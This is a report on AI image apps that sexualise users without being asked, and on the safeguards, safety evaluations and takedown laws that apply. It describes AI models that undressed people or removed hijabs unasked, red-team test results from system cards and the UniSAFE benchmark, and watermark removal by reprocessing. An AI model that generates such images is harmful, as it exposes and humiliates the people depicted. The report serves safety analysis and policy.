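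Research on trauma is more extensive but harder to apply. *Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) prevalence*, which combines the results of earlier reviews, found the disorder in 25.42% of people after intentional events and 22.48% after unintentional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. An older review, *A Systematic Review of PTSD Prevalence and Trajectories*, found that PTSD was more common one month after unintentional events than after intentional ones, but the rate then fell for unintentional events and rose for intentional ones. Intent might therefore affect how long people take to recover more than it affects the first shock.

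These reviews cover events such as disasters and sexual assaults, and the people who experience them differ in more ways than whether someone meant to hurt them. Most accidental nudes would not qualify as traumatic events under psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which requires actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. McGlynn and colleagues also object to measuring image-based abuse mainly by diagnoses, because a person can lose friends, give up a public role or live in fear of discovery without having a diagnosable disorder.

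### Which harms an accident shares with an attack

"Harm" in these studies covers several things with different causes. The table compares five of them across two kinds of accident and a deliberate attack. In the first kind of accident, a woman uploads her own selfie and nobody else sees the result. In the second, somebody else publishes a picture of her that the app sexualised without being asked.

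| Source of harm | Own selfie, seen alone | Published by mistake | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing herself sexualised | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she finds out |
| Knowing that others have seen it | No | Yes | Often |
| Fear that it will spread | Possibly, if the provider keeps a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Being targeted by someone she knows | No | No, though she may suspect it | Often |
| Being disbelieved | Possibly | Possibly | Often |

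Users' own accounts can illustrate these harms but not measure them. The first harm comes from the picture itself, so it is almost the same whether the picture was an accident or an attack. Georgie Purcell, for example, grouped her picture with leaked and AI-generated ones, even though the broadcaster blamed its software. A customer like Melissa Heikkilä, whose Lensa portraits showed generic Asian women, has no attacker to be angry with, but she learns how the software tends to depict women like her.

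Whether other people see the picture depends on what happens after the app makes it. By the time Elizabeth Laraki found her altered picture in a conference advertisement, strangers could already see it. Their reactions would not have depended on whether a person or a program had added the bra. An accidental nude that gets out would reach the same audience as other sexual deepfakes. Hedrih reports that 18% of adults in the three-country survey had deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes, mostly out of curiosity, and that men were more likely than women to say they felt amused or aroused.

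A picture made with good intentions can still leave its subject afraid that it will spread later. A participant in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described making affectionate videos with her boyfriend in an app, for fun. Neither of them had meant any harm, but after they broke up and she married somebody else, he sent the videos to her husband. A man who keeps an accidental nude of a friend puts her in a similar position, because she depends on his goodwill for as long as the file exists. Deleting it removes most of that danger, provided she believes he has done it and the company hasn't kept a copy.

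The clearest difference is that an accident has no attacker. According to Hedrih, the people who admitted making or sharing sexual deepfakes most often targeted current or former sexual partners. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and also found that perpetrators often chose people in their close social networks. Such a victim has to deal with both the picture and a betrayal by someone she trusted. She may also worry about what he will do next, since he has already shown that he is willing to hurt her or doesn't care whether he does. The friend who wanted balloons poses no such threat, and a woman who believes him is spared the betrayal and the worry, which may be the worst part of an attack.

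Eaton and colleagues note that victims of image-based sexual abuse often meet scepticism about how distressed they are. If the image is a deepfake, sceptics can also say that it isn't real. Flynn and colleagues write that this argument was the justification for leaving sexual deepfakes out of the law on intimate images in England and Wales until 2023.

A woman whose photo is sexualised by accident may face the same reaction, and may also be suspected of causing the image herself. By blaming Lensa's nudes on user misconduct, the app's maker implied that women who had uploaded ordinary selfies had broken the rules. Laraki had to check her original photograph before she could be sure she was not at fault.

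The innocent user can be disbelieved too. If he warns his friend about the picture, his explanation that it was an accident will sound like the excuse that deliberate offenders give, and she may feel betrayed even though he didn't betray her. Better evidence could largely prevent this harm.

### A study that would test the difference

A vignette experiment could come close to an answer without making a nude of anyone. Participants would imagine that a friend's app had produced a topless picture of them. The researchers would describe the same picture to everyone but randomly vary its origin: the friend requested it, the friend chose a suggestive style, the friend asked for a birthday card and the app's log proves it, or the friend says he asked for a card but can't prove it. They would also vary who else had seen it (nobody, a few friends or the public). Participants would rate their own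 distress, fear and sense of betrayal separately from how much they blamed the friend and the company.

The researchers would need about 390 people for each of these origins to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two of them, since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392. Four origins would require nearly 1,600 participants, fewer than Eaton and colleagues recruited.

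Imagined distress may differ from real distress, so researchers would also have to find people who have experienced accidents. They could do this cheaply by adding a question to large prevalence surveys, asking whether an app had ever produced a sexualised picture of the respondent that nobody had asked for. If 1% of the people in the ten-country survey had said yes, researchers would have found about 167 people. They could compare these people with victims of deliberate abuse whose pictures were equally explicit and had reached a similar number of viewers. They would need to ask participants what they believed the maker had intended, and interview both groups again after a year in case the groups differ in how long their distress lasts.

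## Whether it can be prevented, and at what cost

Suppose a woman uploads a head-and-shoulders selfie to a portrait app and orders 50 pictures. The company that trained the image model can reduce the chance that any of them is a nude. The app's provider can check her selfie, limit what the model changes and inspect each picture before she sees it. Each safeguard misses some sexualised pictures, and several also block harmless ones. Together they could make unrequested nudes rare, but an app with a million customers would probably still send out some.

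### Before she uploads the selfie

The developer can start by removing sexual pictures from the training data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company uses classifiers to reduce the amount of explicit material its models learn from. Unlike a filter that refuses bad prompts, this can help even when the customer asks for something innocent.

Filtering the training data isn't enough to prevent this. F-Lite, a model trained only on pictures labelled safe for work, still produced pictures that women rated as unsafe. When Stability AI strictly filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, it also removed so many ordinary pictures of people that users found it harder to generate people well. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1, and Ghosh and Caliskan then found that this version produced sexualised pictures of Latin American women. Most app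 providers can't filter the data at all, because they build on a model that someone else has trained.

Developers can also correct a model's bias while it generates a picture. The *Strike a POSE* study, which measured how differently models depict women and men, includes a method for doing this. The layout of a picture forms in the early steps, so for the first 21% to 40% of them (depending on the generator) the software averages two predictions:

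early prediction = ½ × (prediction for "man" + prediction for "woman")

For the remaining steps, the software uses only the gender the user asked for, so the pose forms before the software is limited to one of the two words.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that this method removed 58% to 72% of the difference in posture, activity and similar features that appeared when a prompt named a job. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender, and generating them took about 1.2 times as much computation. Adding a corrective instruction to the prompt removed only 14% to 18% of the difference. An older method that pushes the model away from stereotypes overcorrected on two generators, reversing some of the differences and making the overall difference larger than before.

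The method is least effective on clothing. Differences in expression and attire fell by only 13% to 28%, because these details form later, when the software is already using only the word "woman". The test also covered only prompts that named a job, whereas the models had given women bare shoulders in portraits whose prompts named no job. The study did not test uploaded faces, which carry their own information about gender that averaging two words would not remove.

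A cheaper option for a portrait app is to specify a shirt and jacket in the prompts it writes. Naming a job closed the bare-shoulders gap, so this is probably the best value of all the safeguards, but it is useless for styles that appeal to users because the clothes are a surprise.

### Checking the selfie

A provider can check whether an uploaded photo shows a real person. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, the company restricted uploads showing photorealistic people when it launched the video generator. This prevents most face insertion, wanted and unwanted. A portrait app can't adopt the same restriction because its purpose is to insert real faces, so its upload check is mainly useful for keeping out photos of children.

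The established tools for protecting children detect abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and running a classifier made by the non-profit Thorn to find new ones. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends similar tools to developers who build on its models. These tools are important, but an app could install all of them and still accept a 14-year-old's selfie or school photograph, because ordinary photos of children are not abuse material.

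To catch a minor's selfie, the provider has to estimate age from the face. Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the app rejects everyone who appears to be under 18, about a quarter of 16-year-olds will get through. To let through only 1% of them, it would have to reject everyone who appears to be under 23, which would turn away about 95% of 18-year-olds and half of 23-year-olds. The app could let those customers prove their age with an identity document, but the provider would then hold copies of passports in order to make cartoon avatars.

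The provider can also ask whether the person in the photograph agrees. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in 2025, people could record a short video of themselves, choose who might use their likeness and withdraw permission later. This is much better than Muse Image's opt-out, and it would stop a colleague from uploading someone's photograph without her knowledge. But it does little to prevent unrequested sexualisation, because people give permission before they see the result. A woman who lets her friends use her face hasn't approved the pictures the app makes of her, and a customer who uploads her own selfie has already agreed to its use.

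Letting the depicted person approve each finished picture before anyone else sees it would help more. Elizabeth Laraki could have rejected the advertisement with the invented bra before the conference published it. But she would still have had to look at it, so approval should follow the automatic checks, not replace them.

### Keeping her clothes and body

If a user only wants a dog added to a snapshot, the software doesn't need to change the person in it. A separate program can outline the person's body and clothes, and the provider can then copy that part of the original photograph into the result unchanged. This can also preserve details that have nothing to do with modesty. Tech Times UK reported that an AI edit removed the visible signs of Rhiannon Morgan's skin condition from her workplace photograph, and copying her face and skin from the original would have kept them.

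The method fails where the photograph has nothing to copy. Georgie Purcell's bare midriff and Laraki's bra were in areas that the software had to add. The method also fails for the customer with the selfie, because her picture stops at the shoulders and she wants a new outfit anyway. It could partly work for virtual fitting, where the tool has to replace the clothes but could keep the shape of the body. That would have prevented Google's tool from adding breasts under a T-shirt. The tool would have to allow for bulky clothes such as padded coats, though, or it would reject many winter clothes.

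Where copying is impossible, the provider can compare the portrait with the selfie. Software can estimate how much of a person's visible body is bare skin, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did in their experiments on reward models. If the selfie shows a crew-neck jumper and the portrait shows a bare chest, and nobody asked for a change of neckline, the app can discard the portrait. The check only needs to determine whether the portrait exposes something that the customer had covered and did not ask to uncover, not whether the portrait is sexual. It would miss a sexual pose, and there is little to compare if the selfie shows only a face.

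### Checking the finished pictures

The last automatic safeguard is a nudity classifier. It gives each picture a score, and the provider blocks every picture that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more nudes but also more pictures of people in swimsuits.

A provider that allows nudes of imaginary adults can use a lower threshold for blocking images that show a real person. This is easy in a portrait app, because every picture contains the face the customer uploaded. A general image generator can apply the same rule to uploaded photographs, but Grok produced a topless Taylor Swift without one. In such cases the provider needs software that recognises famous faces, which won't recognise private individuals.

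When the classifier flags a picture, the app can withhold it and generate another. The customer may never notice, and a false alarm only makes her wait a little longer. But the replacement comes from the same model, so it has the same chance of being sexualised as the first. If a customer's face and chosen style often lead to nudes, the app will keep making them and will depend on the classifier to catch each one.

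### A million packs

The effect of a classifier is easy to calculate if both its success rate and the model's failure rate are known. Suppose that 1% of the model's raw pictures are sexualised and that the classifier catches 95% of those. The chance that a given picture is sexualised and slips through is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

For a pack of 50 pictures, if each one carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one slips through is

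1 − 0.9995^50 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%.

The classifier cuts the share of packs containing a sexualised picture of the customer from 39% to about 2.5%. If the app sells a million packs, about 25,000 customers will still find such a picture of themselves.

The risk may not be spread evenly. In the lopsided case described earlier, 5% of customers have a face and style that produce sexualised pictures 20% of the time, and the rest face no risk. After filtering, each picture of the customers at risk has a 1% chance of being sexualised, so 39% of these customers receive at least one. That is about 20,000 packs in a million, close to the 25,000 expected if the risk is spread evenly. But in the lopsided case, a woman who complains and gets a free second pack has a 39% chance of receiving at least one more sexualised picture.

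The classifier will also block some harmless pictures. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of them. A million packs contain 50 million pictures, of which 500,000 are sexualised and 49.5 million are not. The classifier would correctly block 475,000 and wrongly block 990,000. About two-thirds of the blocked pictures would be harmless, because harmless pictures are so much more common.

These false alarms amount to one wrongly blocked picture per pack, which the app can replace. The provider could be much stricter. With a lower threshold, the classifier might catch 99% of the sexualised pictures and wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary ones. About 5,000 sexualised pictures would then slip through instead of 25,000, but there would be nearly four million more false alarms, or roughly 200 discarded pictures for each additional sexualised picture caught. If a picture costs a cent to generate, the provider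 would pay about $2 to spare a customer a sexualised picture of herself, and it would be hard to defend not paying that.

### What providers and researchers have measured

Real classifiers may do worse than 95%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. In the standard mode, the model generated 3,112 images, and an AI grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The company's checks caught 96.1% of those.

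That figure combines a check on the prompt with a check on the images. The prompt check can't help the woman who asked for business portraits, because there is nothing wrong with her prompt. The relevant figure for her is the 87.3% that the image check caught by itself. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the image check caught only 76.9%, although the model also produced far fewer forbidden images.

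The table applies those rates to the portrait app, still assuming that 1% of its raw pictures are sexualised.

| Share of sexualised pictures caught | Chance that a picture slips through | Affected packs per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 395,000 |
| 95% (assumed) | 0.05% | 25,000 |
| 87.3% (OpenAI's image check, standard mode) | 0.13% | 62,000 |
| 76.9% (OpenAI's image check, thinking mode) | 0.23% | 109,000 |

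The last two rows are only a rough guide. OpenAI did not break these results down by type of image, and its check may be better at spotting a nude than, say, a political fake. Deliberately difficult prompts may also produce images that are harder to classify than an accidental nude.

The card for version 2.5 gives separate results for sexual content. With the main model, Sunburst, 0.52% of the hostile sexual prompts led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen, compared with 1.04% for a second model, Flare, and 2.07% for the older version 2.0. The lower rates are weak evidence of progress, because the percentages match one, two and four images out of 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden images shown was statistically significant.

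Across all categories, 77% of the hostile prompts given to Sunburst ended in a safe image, compared with only 10.4% of the sexual prompts. The safeguards blocked nearly all the other sexual prompts, some of them before the model had drawn anything, so we can't tell from the 0.52% figure how often the image check would miss a nude that followed a harmless request.

The card also doesn't give a separate figure for real people. It groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to trick the system in a catch-all category. In that category, 1.64% of Sunburst's prompts led to a forbidden image that would have been shown. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety documents, now also lists a card for version 2.6.

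Independent researchers tested several companies' models on the same cases in *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,802 safety tests. Some were image-editing tasks in which the photograph and the instruction each looked harmless but together called for a harmful result. Three AI models judged the outcomes, and their ratings closely matched those of human annotators. GPT-5 produced a harmful image in 29.0% of the editing tasks, Gemini 2.5 in 51.6% and the openly available Qwen-Image in 57.4%.

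These numbers come from tests that covered violence, hate, forged documents and misuse of trademarks as well as sexual content, so the 29% for GPT-5 is not the rate at which it undressed people. The models did comparatively well on sexual content. The companies have since released newer models.

None of the open models in the study showed any sign of a working safety filter, so a provider that builds a portrait app on one has to add its own. GPT-5 did better than Gemini mostly because it refused more often, not because its pictures were safer, and refusals are little help when the request is harmless.

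Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* also describes internal safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. These tests are essential for finding out what a malicious user could do, but they can't show how often ordinary customers get nudes they didn't ask for.

No provider appears to publish how often its system sexualises people without being asked. Neither of the two OpenAI cards includes that rate, or the share of ordinary pictures that the safeguards block by mistake. A portrait app's provider could measure the rate cheaply by generating pictures of consenting volunteers from the app's normal prompts. If 6,000 raw pictures included no sexualised ones, the provider could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 2,000, as long as the volunteers were varied enough to include the kinds of people the app is most likely to sexualise.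 If the app withholds flagged pictures, its provider already has much of the necessary data and would only need people to check a sample of the blocked pictures and a sample of those let through.

### Ordinary pictures that get blocked

Users of Google's image models complain that the filters are already too strict. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that the filter had flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another called the model "unusable" for legitimate swimwear and lingerie advertising. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user objected that the filter blocked sleepwear, and a developer described a similar problem with a virtual try-on feature that uses customers' own photographs.

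People post in such threads because something has gone wrong, so the complaints can show who is harmed by false alarms but not how common they are. A portrait app can replace a wrongly blocked picture with another, but a shop that sells bikinis needs a picture of the particular bikini it is selling. A strict threshold is therefore easy to justify for business portraits but much harder for swimwear, where the customer has chosen to show some skin.

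The same goes for people who upload a photograph that already contains nudity. OpenAI's safeguards check the pictures users upload as well as the ones the software produces. If a classifier reacts to an uncovered breast, the software may turn away a mother who wants to brighten a breastfeeding picture, a patient preparing a talk about her mastectomy, or a student restoring a scan of a Renaissance painting. A replacement picture would be no use to them. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, and the company later admitted the mistake.

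These errors probably affect women more than men. In 2023 the Guardian journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested image classifiers from large technology companies on hundreds of photographs of men and women exercising, in underwear or having medical examinations. The classifiers tended to rate photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. Microsoft's classifier rated a US cancer institute's photograph of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence.

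An average error rate can hide such differences. In the million-pack example, the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary pictures. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the women's pictures and 1% of the men's, and the app had equal numbers of each, the average would still be 2%, but three out of four wrongly blocked pictures would show women. The replacements would also tend to show women in higher necklines, since those pictures pass the filter. Many customers of a headshot app would welcome that, but in a fashion app the same filter would restrict what women can wear while still allowing bare-chested men.

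A safeguard meant to protect women from sexualisation can flag pictures as sexual simply because they show women's bodies. That is a good reason to measure false alarms separately for women and men, and to prefer comparing each picture with the original photograph where possible. A portrait app still has good reason to use a classifier, because a false alarm loses a woman only one spare portrait, while a correct detection may stop the app from showing a nude image of her.

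### A hijab and a dress

Any classifier also depends on someone's decision about which parts of the body are private. The Guardian's October 2026 test revealed such a decision, because ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove her dress. SmarterArticles reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Grok called removing the hijab "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) similarly describes chatbots treating the removal of a veil as a simple styling change.

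People have also used AI to change the religious or cultural clothing of real women. In September 2026 Julien Odoul, a deputy for France's National Rally, posted an AI-altered photograph of a stranger crossing a street, with her hijab and long dress replaced by uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. In January, WIRED had reviewed 500 of Grok's images and found that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added it. X's announcement of new restrictions that month mentioned "revealing clothing such as bikinis" but not headscarves.

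SmarterArticles argues that companies draw the line at bare skin because they borrowed their categories from laws and platform rules about intimate images. That explanation is plausible, and the line has some merit. Almost any woman could lose her job or her safety over a nude image, whereas most people show their hair in public every day. A company that refused every request to remove headwear would also stop people from editing out a baseball cap. But for a woman who covers her hair in front of all men outside her family, a realistic picture of her without the hijab exposes what she has chosen to keep private.

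All of those edits were deliberate, but apps also remove hijabs without being asked. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 widely used paid image and headshot platforms. Twenty-two removed the hijab entirely and generated hair in its place. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes keeping a distorted piece of the covering. The apps offered no way to keep the hijab or to consent to its removal.

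This is a newspaper piece, not a full study, and it counts platforms rather than pictures. Even so, no comparable test of ordinary requests has found unrequested nudity on close to 22 of 25 platforms. The researcher suspects that the training data contained too few women in hijabs. A nudity classifier would have passed all of these portraits, because no company's definition of nudity covers a woman with uncovered hair and a buttoned jacket.

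Comparing the portrait with the uploaded selfie would have caught that the app had uncovered the customer's hair without being asked. A provider can check for such changes without deciding whether hair is intimate, because the customer settled that question when she chose what to wear in her selfie.

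## Tracing images, removing them and getting redress

Even a well-filtered portrait app will probably send out some sexualised pictures. A woman who finds one of herself may want to know how it was made, get it off the internet, or make the company delete her photographs and pay for her distress. Most of the laws that could help her were written to deal with deliberate abuse, and some help only if she can identify who was responsible. Others apply equally to accidents because they don't require anyone to prove why the picture was made.

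### Metadata, watermarks and logs

A provenance record is signed metadata, a watermark or a log that shows how somebody made an image and with which tool. The best-known format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The generator attaches a record listing the tool and steps such as "created" or "edited". It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture and signs both the record and the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

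A valid signature proves who vouched for the record, but not that everything in it is true. The record is also often missing by the time the picture reaches the person who needs it, because screenshots don't copy it and many social networks and messaging apps strip metadata from uploads.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can. The mark usually survives screenshots, compression and light cropping. Heavy editing can destroy it, and Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that reprocessing a picture with another generative model removes several kinds of invisible watermark. The detector also recognises only pictures from tools that use SynthID. Finding the mark is therefore good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but not finding it is only weak evidence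 that AI wasn't used.

That evidence is valuable to someone whose colleagues think they have seen a real photograph of her. It could also have spared Elizabeth Laraki the search for her original photograph. But a watermark on the topless birthday card would show only that an image generator made it, not whether anyone asked for nudity, because a nude that a colleague had deliberately requested from the same app would carry the same mark.

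To tell whether a user asked for a sexualised image, investigators need the provider's log of the uploaded photograph, the typed text and the chosen style. They also need any text the company added, because avatar apps write their own prompts. If the log also includes the starting noise and the model version, engineers can usually regenerate the picture and confirm that an innocent request, such as one for balloons, produced it.

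A log doesn't show why a man kept pressing the button, and when someone runs an open model on his own computer, there is no provider to keep a log.

The larger problem is that the provider controls the log and may not want to share it, because a log that clears the user points to a fault in the product. A screenshot of the harmless request won't persuade a suspicious friend, since anyone can fake one. A provider could solve this cheaply by giving users a signed receipt for each generation, showing what they typed and which style they chose. The man with the birthday card could then prove what he asked for without the company's help. The receipt should be separate from the picture, because people may not want to reveal their prompts whenever they share an image.

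### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated or manipulated images in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market, including most of the portrait apps people use, had until December 2 to comply. Companies that ignore the duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

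The marking has to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". In December 2025 a draft EU code of practice asked companies to combine metadata with a watermark, because neither is reliable alone.

Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. A company whose software extends photographs might claim this exemption because most of the picture stays the same. That argument would be weak, because the tool can generate an unbuttoned blouse and because people are least likely to suspect AI in a photograph that is mostly real.

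Full compliance with Article 50 would not let the woman on the birthday card find out whether her friend had asked for the nude, because the article doesn't require providers to record the request in the mark or show her the log.

### Removing a picture in the United States

Removing an image is simpler than tracing it, at least in principle, because a platform can take it down without knowing who was responsible for it. The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a criminal offence and also gives people a procedure for getting intimate images removed.

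The person in the picture can complain to the platform or authorise someone else to do so. The complaint must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, where to find the picture, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. She doesn't need to know who made the picture or whether anyone meant to make it, so the procedure is well suited to pictures that an app sexualised by accident.

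The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. Within that time it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, says in its guidance that people without an account on the platform can complain too. It recommends giving each request a number so that people can track it.

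The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It doesn't cover email or services that mostly publish material they have selected themselves, such as a broadcaster's news site. A portrait app that shows its pictures only to the customer probably isn't covered, since it is not a forum and has published nothing.

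The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. If an avatar app returned ten different nudes of a customer and somebody posted them all, she would have to identify each one. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, warns that victims may struggle to keep up with a technology that quickly produces many distinct images. Pfefferkorn also expects complaints about bikini and lingerie pictures, which the Act doesn't cover.

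If a platform does nothing, she can report it to the FTC. The agency began enforcing the duty on May 19 and opened a complaint website the same day (FTC, 2026). One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform, according to an FTC video, and she doesn't need to list duplicates. Platforms that break the rules face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. That money doesn't go to her, and this part of the Act gives her no right to sue the platform.

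The FTC has mostly sent letters so far. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the agency reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others of their duties in the week before the deadline. It then warned 12 nudification services that they seemed to have no complaint procedure. The agency states in its warning letter that the letter is not "a formal determination" that the recipient broke the law. It doesn't appear to have taken any platform to court over the 48-hour removal duty yet.

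The Justice Department went further in June, though against different targets, when it seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigned for the Act, celebrates the first domain seizures under the law in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Shutting down sites devoted to deepfakes is useful, but it does not show how quickly an ordinary platform deals with one woman's complaint.

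### How platforms respond to complaints

Before the Act, complaining to X about a nude could be futile. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X. The pictures showed five invented women, each duplicated ten times, and the team had checked that none of the faces matched a real person. They reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

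X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within about 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the others in three weeks and sent no notice to the accounts that had posted them.

X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of a given woman within minutes of each other, so it may have made only five separate decisions about them, which would make the sample smaller than it looks. But even with five groups of pictures on each side, such a complete split would be unlikely by chance. If five of the ten groups were going to disappear however they were reported, the chance that all five would be copyright-reported ones is 1 in 252.

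The copyright reports had to be longer and more detailed because X asked for more information when the researchers tried a brief one. That might explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's explanation: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

Copyright is still a poor remedy for most people. When someone files a copyright complaint, X passes their name and address to whoever posted the picture, which is alarming if the poster is a stalker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, note that the American copyright law on removals was designed to protect copyright holders. The holder is normally whoever took the photograph, so a woman has a claim to her own selfie but not to a friend's snapshot of her.

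The claim also depends on how the app works. An editing model that keeps most of her selfie has copied her photograph. A generator that receives only a list of numbers describing her face may have copied nothing that copyright protects, even though the result looks exactly like her.

The new law should have improved matters on X, but the evidence so far covers only how people can report pictures. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 platforms in May 2026 and found a way to report such pictures on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act. Bluesky seemed to require people to log in first, and the journalists found no option in Snap's app that mentioned deepfakes. They did not test whether complaints led to removal.

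Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 audit since the Act took effect. A repeat would be difficult because a complaint under the Act has to come from an identifiable person who did not consent, which rules out both invented women and volunteers who agreed to the test. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how long removal takes. Those figures would be more useful than another small audit if the companies count honestly.

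A study of dedicated forums is less encouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared sections for sexual deepfakes on three forums with sections for other pornography. Users shared and requested more deepfakes after the Act passed and MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for such material, closed. However, this was about a year before the Act required platforms to remove anything, and people who seek out a deepfake forum behave differently from people who post a birthday card.

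Forty-eight hours may also be too slow for a picture that spreads quickly. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used a year of removal data from five large platforms to simulate how illegal posts spread. Removal within hours greatly reduced how many people saw the posts, but removal after the longer delays in the data did not. A two-day limit is more useful for an accidental nude that only a few friends have noticed. The main fear then is that an employer will find the picture next year, and removing it on the second day still prevents that.

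### Matching copies

Removing one post does little good if somebody can upload the picture again. In a preliminary test in 2024, X didn't even connect copies that were already on the site. When Li and colleagues reported one, a duplicate from the same account stayed up.

Platforms can find copies of a picture by hash matching. Software reduces the picture to a short code, or hash, which describes features such as its pattern of light and dark. Slightly altered copies produce similar codes, so a platform can recognise them by comparing codes without storing the picture. PDQ, a common method that Meta released, uses 256-bit codes, and two pictures typically count as a match if no more than about 31 bits differ.

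StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults use this method themselves. The user selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which calculates the code. Only the code leaves the device, and participating companies compare it with what people upload to their services. The user can do this before anyone posts the picture, so StopNCII is one of the few tools that can prevent publication. The FTC encourages platforms to share codes of removed pictures with StopNCII and with a similar American service for pictures of children.

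Li and colleagues warn that edited versions can get past hash matching. A newly generated picture of the same woman also has a different hash, so the service can't stop an app from making another nude of her.

Images made by accident can be harder to block because she needs the file to calculate a code for it. If her friend deletes the card at once, as he should, she can't do this. Usually she won't need a code, since no copy remains to be shared, but if the provider or a platform has kept one, she can no longer block it. He could avoid this by telling her before he deletes the card and letting her decide, though many people would understandably rather not have that conversation.

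### Removal rules in Britain and Australia

In February 2026 the British government announced a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, which it planned to add through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. The limit doesn't seem to be in force yet. Ofcom had proposed in 2025 that platforms use hash matching to detect such images.

The American rule deals with accidental images better than the British one. If Grok posts a nude that nobody requested, X might argue in Britain that the post isn't illegal content, whereas a platform in the United States has to remove the picture regardless of intent.

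In Australia, someone who finds an intimate image of herself online can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, a public official who can order the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted it to take it down, normally within 24 hours. This applies to both real and altered images. In 2025 a court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women.

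The Australian definition of an intimate image is also unusually broad. It can include a picture of someone without religious or cultural clothing that she always wears in public. If an app replaced a woman's hijab with hair, she could not use the intimate image rules in Britain or the United States to have the portrait removed. In Australia she might be able to, but only if the picture also showed her in circumstances where she could reasonably expect privacy, and a headshot app would normally place her in an office.

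### False complaints

Many lawyers and digital rights groups think fast removal encourages false complaints. Jess Miers, a law professor, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Anyone willing to sign a false statement could try to get a rival's swimsuit photographs, a sex worker's lawful advertising or a rude cartoon of a politician taken down.

The incentives support this worry. The Act protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but they can be fined for leaving up one they should have removed. If a platform thinks a complaint has only a 1% chance of being valid and expects the maximum fine for wrongly refusing it, refusing has an expected cost of about $531, while removing the picture costs nothing under the Act. The person who posted it has no right of appeal, and the Act contains no penalty for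 complaining in bad faith. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach, and she is particularly worried about trans people and sex workers.

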